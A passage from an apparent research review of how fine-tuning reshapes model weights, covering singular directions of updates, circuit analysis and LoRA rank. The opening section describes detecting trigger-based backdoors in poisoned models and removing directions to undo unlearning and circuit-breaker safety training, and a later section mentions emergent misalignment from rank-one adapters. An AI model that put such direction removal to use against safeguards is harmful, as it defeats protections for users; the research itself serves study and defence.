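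The direction of the change in activations was better than its size for detecting triggered prompts. The baseline used the total size of the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts in the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, while the singular directions detected at least 98.7% in each.

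In one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. This direction was only the twelfth strongest in its update, so a rank-1 edit would have discarded it. A direction's strength in ΔW is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular behaviour.

An alarm establishes only that activations along a direction accompany the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the directions during use, by subtracting from each activation a the part that lies along the direction u:

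a − (a · u)u

In the model trained to forget hazardous material, this edit restored 77% of the original performance on biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions. In the circuit-breaker model, the same edit and a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. The Harry Potter model was the hardest to change back.

The edit adds no biological knowledge, so the restored knowledge must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning had at least partly blocked access to this older knowledge, and the block depended on the removed directions. The block may be new, or it may use a direction through which the pretrained model already disrupted or redirected its output. Removing the directions does not show which is true.

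### Reading the directions of published models

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown behaviours in three published chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations along every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what each set had in common.

Some of the summaries predicted behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in their description, Llama had two and OLMo had one. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but the small counts for Llama and OLMo did not predict which of them would use emoji more.

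Other summaries were too broad to be useful. "Multilingual" appeared in 47–67% of them, depending on the model. About 2–4% of the examples in OLMo's two published fine-tuning sets concerned politics, yet none of the model's directions had a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training data can have little effect on behaviour, and recommend behavioural tests as the main check. An update can also change behaviour through directions below the top 20, or through patterns that no single direction captures.

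### Updates without a dominant direction

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* studies updates whose energy is spread across many directions. Its main example is MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3. In the decoder, the part that processes text, the 32 strongest directions held on average 10–14% of the update's energy in each type of attention matrix and only 3–4% in each type of MLP matrix. The updates in the second pair, Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, also had high effective rank.

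The audit uses the spectra only to decide what to test, and bases its claims about behaviour on edited models. It measures the share of the medical gain that an edited model retains:

(edited score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

The score is accuracy on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. The full decoder updates retained 0.974 of the gain for MedGemma and 1.183 for HuatuoGPT. HuatuoGPT's value is above 1 because the edited model did slightly better than the specialist. Its total gain was only 4.5 percentage points, or about 82 questions, so a difference of 0.1 is about eight questions.

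The MLP updates alone retained 0.70 of MedGemma's gain, more than the attention updates did, but they also contain 83% of the parameters in the update. The audit therefore compared them with random sets of matrices of matching size. Sets with the same number of parameters retained 0.81 of the gain on average, and sets with the same energy retained 0.56. For HuatuoGPT, the MLP updates retained 1.02, the parameter-matched sets 1.12, and the energy-matched sets 1.10. Because many other large parts of the update also retained much of the gain, these results don't show that the medical skill is in the MLP layers.

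Removing the MLP updates from the complete specialists left 0.36 of the gain in MedGemma and 0.29 in HuatuoGPT. Removing the attention updates left 0.70 and 0.76. HuatuoGPT's 0.76 should match the 1.02 for the MLP updates alone, since the decoder edits cover only attention and MLP matrices. The mismatch might be because the removal tests may have started from the released specialist, which has its own embeddings and other small parameters. The gap is about 22 questions, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

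The studies of single directions would benefit from similar controls. For RLVR, a control could test whether the second or the hundredth direction brings the same gain when scaled to the size of the full update. If it does, the strongest direction is enough to produce the gain, but it is not the only one that can. Xie and Alanwar matched the size of their artificial updates in this way to study when intruders appear, not to find which directions support a skill.

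### Putting names to the directions of an image model

Directions in an image model can sometimes be named. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied CLIP, whose image and text encoders place pictures and phrases in a shared space. They computed the SVD of the matrix that determines what each attention head reads and writes, then described each output direction as a combination of a few phrases. For example, a direction might be mostly "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Their algorithm looks for phrases that are similar to one another and together reproduce the direction, because the closest mathematical fit is often a set of unrelated phrases.

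In the pretrained model, these descriptions were good enough to guide edits. One test used pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. Removing the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% in the group where the model was least accurate. Removing the same number of random directions lowered both accuracies slightly, so the gains depended on which directions were removed.

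Gentile and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to recognise species of flowers, breeds of pets and species of birds, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The singular vectors of the attention heads hardly changed with either method. When they described the directions of ΔW itself in words, most were related to the task, as judged by a language model. The descriptions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" after training on flowers, and "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" after training on pets. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly re-weights a stable set of features rather than learning entirely new ones.

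The stability under LoRA may be compatible with the intruders in language models, because the measurements differ. Gentile and colleagues compared whole sets of singular vectors, which could easily miss one or two intruders. They also looked at the last four layers of an image model trained on small datasets.

A separate experiment tested re-weighting more directly, without training. It strengthened the pretrained directions whose descriptions matched a classification task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. These small gains are evidence that changing strengths alone can help. Fixed rules set the new strengths, and training them might have worked better.

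We can learn little from the names about whether a direction is new. CLIP's text encoder places every phrase in the shared space, so the algorithm has to describe even an entirely new direction in terms of concepts that CLIP could already represent. "Alpine flowers" could name a feature that the pretrained head already produced, or one it learned during fine-tuning. To tell them apart, we would have to check whether the pretrained head already produced that output for pictures of alpine flowers, and whether later layers already used it.

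## Checking weight signatures against circuit analysis

A spectral measure can show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or reused an existing one only if its values differ between the two cases. To test this, researchers need a way to tell the cases apart without using spectra. The main candidate is circuit analysis, which traces the parts of a model that carry out a task.

### How researchers find a circuit

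A circuit is the set of components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, that carry out a task, together with the connections between them. Researchers often find one by patching. They run the model on a prompt and on an altered prompt with a different answer, then copy one activation from the second run into the first. If the correct answer becomes much less likely, the component or connection that carries this activation matters for the task. They then switch off each candidate in turn and discard those that make little difference. Finally, they switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), patching can show that a component causes a behaviour, while a full circuit analysis aims to recover the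 algorithm that leads from input to output.

### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt describes objects in seven boxes and asks what one box contains. Patching picked out 90 attention heads, and pruning reduced these to 72. Some heads find the right object's position in the text and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object's name.

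They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these, Goat and FLoat, were trained on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Guessing gives 14% accuracy, and random sets of heads scored 0–1%.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
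| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Heads that had not improved at all would still have a faithfulness of 66/82, or 0.80, so a score of 0.89 is less complete than it sounds. The old heads alone supply 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning added in Goat and 6 of the 16 in FLoat. A new search in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones, and the additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, it performed as well as the fine-tuned model.

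Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism and added more heads to it, which is reuse in the looser sense. The analysis could have missed new computations in the MLP layers, because it treated all those layers as part of the circuit.

Goat was trained with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning, two methods that usually produce very different updates. Yet the models reached the same accuracy and had circuits of the same size. The study did not measure whether their updates differ in the usual way, but if they do, very different spectra can accompany nearly the same change in a circuit. However, both models were trained on arithmetic problems, so most of each update may have nothing to do with tracking objects.

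### Thin layers over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small models whose abilities they could control. Some were transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a model's weights. The program counted how often the letter "a" appears in a string, and fine-tuning taught the model to count "b" instead.

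In some training sets, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount, so the model learned to keep counting a's and add a constant to get the number of b's. At a learning rate of 0.01, it scored 98.3% on strings with this pattern and 0.2% on strings without it. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an old ability a "wrapper". In one compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

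Similar wrappers appeared in transformers with about 3 million parameters, which had learned to count by ordinary training on strings from an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability.

They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, assuming that a model relearns faster if it still has the old mechanism. Models that had practised both letters well in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely seen *b* took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had learned to count *b* first and had not been trained on *a*. That difference is modest, so relearning speed is weaker evidence that the old mechanism survived in the models that had rarely seen *b*.

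### When the ability was missing beforehand

The same study includes cases in which the model could not do the new task before fine-tuning. The compiled model has no way to count b's. When the training strings did not contain the shortcut pattern, the result depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Accuracy at counting b's | What happened to the old ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27.2% | the model still attended to a's and did not learn to attend to b's |
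| 0.01 | 98.8% | the model attended to both letters, and brief retraining restored counting a's |
| 0.1 | 100% | retraining at a low learning rate did not restore it |

These models would be good test cases for spectral measures, because fine-tuning the same starting weights can produce a wrapper, a new ability beside the old one, or a new ability in its place. A comparison would have to hold the learning rate fixed, because it also affects the number of intruders. At a learning rate of 0.01, the runs that produce the wrapper and the new ability differ only in their training strings.

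The compiled program also shows how little rank a new ability can require. It refers to the letter a only in the step that marks each token as an a or not. A rank-one edit to one matrix, made by hand, could move the mark from a's to b's. The shortcut needs only an added constant, so its minimum rank is also at most one. Training won't necessarily find such small solutions. The edited model would reuse all the later steps of counting, which shows that a missing ability is different from a missing mechanism.

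The models trained on the artificial grammar give a similar result. When only 0.1% of the counting problems in pretraining involved b, the model counted b's with 27.1% accuracy. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps raised this to 100% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only to 51.8% at 0.000001. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities. This fits low learning rates and tasks for which the model already has useful abilities, but it overstates their results as a whole.

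They also trained 91-million-parameter models to write children's stories. One control model saw no stories with plot twists in pretraining, while others saw twists and were then fine-tuned not to write them. Before further training, a classifier labelled 12% of stories from both the control and one of the suppressed models as having twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the suppressed model reached 56% and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps, the rates were 75% and 81%, respectively. The two models differed clearly in how quickly they learned to write twists, but their twist rates at the start and end of this training could not distinguish them.

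### Changes in edges and the choice of rank

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematics tasks that the pretrained models do badly on. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and checked some results on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, rather than patching each one separately, and kept the top 5%.

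The paper treats the model's components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. During fine-tuning, the rate of change was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes, with a similar pattern in LoRA and full fine-tuning. The paper's interpretation is that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

The method itself causes part of this difference. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges can change while the nodes stay the same, but a node cannot enter or leave without changing the circuit's edges. Small changes in the estimated scores can also move edges across the 5% cut-off.

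Most of the circuits found before fine-tuning had a faithfulness above 80%, even when the model got most answers wrong. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes, so a circuit can be faithful to a model that cannot add without performing addition itself.

Wang and colleagues then used the edge changes to set LoRA ranks, which links circuits to rank more directly than the other studies do. They fine-tuned a model once, found the five layers whose edges had changed most, and trained again with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. On number sequences, this gave 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 reached 92.7% with more than twice as many parameters. On multiplication and division, choosing layers by edge changes beat random choice by only half a percentage point.

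These gains suggest that edge changes can help locate the layers where extra rank is useful. However, the selected layers were usually trained at a higher learning rate than the rest. Unless the random layers were too, some of the improvement may come from the learning rate. The method also doesn't specify a rank above which a layer contains new structure.

The ordinary LoRA results give a rough test of whether missing abilities need higher rank. The last column of the table shows how much of the rank-32 gain a rank-2 adapter achieves.

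| Task | Before | LoRA, r = 2 | LoRA, r = 32 | Share of gain at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 72.6% | 80.5% | 87% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 89% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 67.1% | 92.7% | 67% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 91% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 78% |
| Two-step arithmetic | 0.9% | 59.6% | 64.7% | 92% |

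Before fine-tuning, the model was least accurate at two-step arithmetic, such as (61 − 45) × 45, but a rank-2 update achieved a larger share of the gain on this task than on any other. Across the six tasks, low accuracy before fine-tuning was not associated with a need for higher rank.

It is unclear how much of the two-step mechanism was new. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved 47% of additions and subtractions up to 100 and 40% of multiplications and divisions. If it could chain the steps, and its errors on them were independent, we would expect it to solve about 19% of two-step problems. It solved only 0.9%, which suggests that it could not chain them, although the intermediate results might be harder inputs or the answer format might have caused errors. Of the 100 most important edges in the two-step circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 edges of the combined circuits for the separate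 operations. But even the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51. Fine-tuning may mainly have connected existing parts, as update B does in the three-by-three example.

### What rank-one adapters respond to

Adapters of rank one are easier to interpret than larger ones. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains why with the identity

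BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

which holds for any invertible r by r matrix M. The two sides make the same update but pass different numbers through the adapter's bottleneck, so an individual number there has no fixed meaning. At rank one, M is a single number, and the input and output directions are fixed up to scale and sign. An SVD also selects definite directions at higher ranks, but the model need not use each of them as a separate unit.

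Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter on each of 448 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Accuracy rose from 23% to 50% on AIME 2024 and from 83% to 91% on MATH500, compared with 60% and 92% for full fine-tuning. Across these and a set of graduate-level science questions, the adapters recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. This is a large change in behaviour for rank-one updates, though together they still involve 448 pairs of directions and millions of trained numbers.

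Each adapter turns its input into one number, so the researchers could look for the text that makes that number large. Some adapters responded to the word "Wait", which often marks a change of approach, and others to single-letter variables or to position numbers in the names of molecules. A language model classified 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. Removing all the MLP adapters hurt performance much more than removing all the attention adapters, and left the model worse than the original on one of the three tests.

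As with the named directions in CLIP, these descriptions do not show whether an adapter's effect is new. Ward and colleagues tested the effects by adding the output directions to the model's activations, but the results were inconclusive. They saw noticeable changes only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack.

Researchers have also used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines how robust this effect is. It describes a 2025 set-up that produces the effect with a rank-one adapter. The paper's own version trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a single rank-one adapter.

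A rank-one update can still be large. The rank-one adapter uses α = 256, so LoRA multiplies BA by 256. The paper's rank-32 adapters use α = 64, which gives a multiplier of 64/32 = 2. The size of the update also depends on the learned values of B and A, so rank alone doesn't determine it.

Rotation of the adapter's output direction during training is not a reliable sign of the new behaviour either. The TopKLoRA paper reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) linked this rotation to the start of misalignment, but that Isayama and colleagues (2026) found the same rotation when training on harmless data. Even if a single direction can make a model broadly misaligned, it could do so by activating harmful behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

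Adapters of different ranks may also be equally new by a geometric measure. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports principal angles of about 74 degrees between adapter features and base-model features at every rank tested. Higher ranks made more features active without making them more distinct. These angles describe activations. As with intruders, a new direction does not establish a new mechanism.

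### Weights and activations in medical models

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, came closer to a joint test by comparing weights and patching activations in the same models, which were medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. Fine-tuning had mostly added new directions in the MLP layers and amplified existing ones in the attention heads, but patching indicated that corresponding regions had similar functions before and after. Fine-tuning may therefore add new directions to a matrix without changing how functions are divided among regions, although a region with a similar function could still contain a new circuit.

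They also removed the weight changes they had identified as important. Average accuracy on medical questions fell from 72.4% to 25.3% in the Llama model, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% in the Phi model. Phi's medical version started from a model that could already follow instructions, whereas Llama's started from one that had not been trained to do so. Much of Llama's loss may therefore reflect trouble answering in the required form. Medical knowledge is also a poor example of an ability the pretrained model lacked.

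### An experiment with a known answer

None of these studies both measures the spectra of ΔW and traces circuits in the same checkpoints, on a task whose mechanism was clearly missing before fine-tuning. The story-writing experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests a way to do this. Researchers would pretrain two small models from the same random weights on nearly the same data, but include examples of the task for only one. They would then train both models the same way to suppress the behaviour, so that both fail the task equally often.

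The researchers would first check that the mechanism is present in one model and absent from the other. Patching could do part of this. Another option is circuit probing, which the review of developmental interpretability describes as a search for the smallest set of weights that can compute a chosen intermediate value, such as how many times a letter appears. A third model could represent cases like two-step arithmetic by having all the parts of the mechanism but no training on using them together.

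All three models would then learn the task from the same examples, with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. Researchers should use a second circuit analysis to identify which runs count as construction, because even a model that has the old mechanism might build another one instead of reviving it.

The updates would also need equal norms. Multiplying an update by a constant leaves its stable rank unchanged but can create intruders, so a difference in norm could be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. Researchers could save a checkpoint from each run when its update reaches a chosen norm, then compare the runs again at equal accuracy. If construction consistently needed a larger update to reach the same accuracy, the update's norm would be a simpler sign of construction than any measure of rank.

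Each condition would need several random seeds and more than one learning rate and optimiser, since AdamW and SGD can reach similar scores with updates of very different rank. The researchers would choose a cut-off for each spectral measure on some tasks and apply it unchanged to others. To be useful, a measure would have to identify construction better than update size does, even when the rank limit or optimiser changes.

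Models of 3 to 91 million parameters would need little enough compute to make many such runs practical. The test would be harder to repeat on a large language model, because its pretraining data are so broad that researchers could rarely be sure a mechanism was missing.
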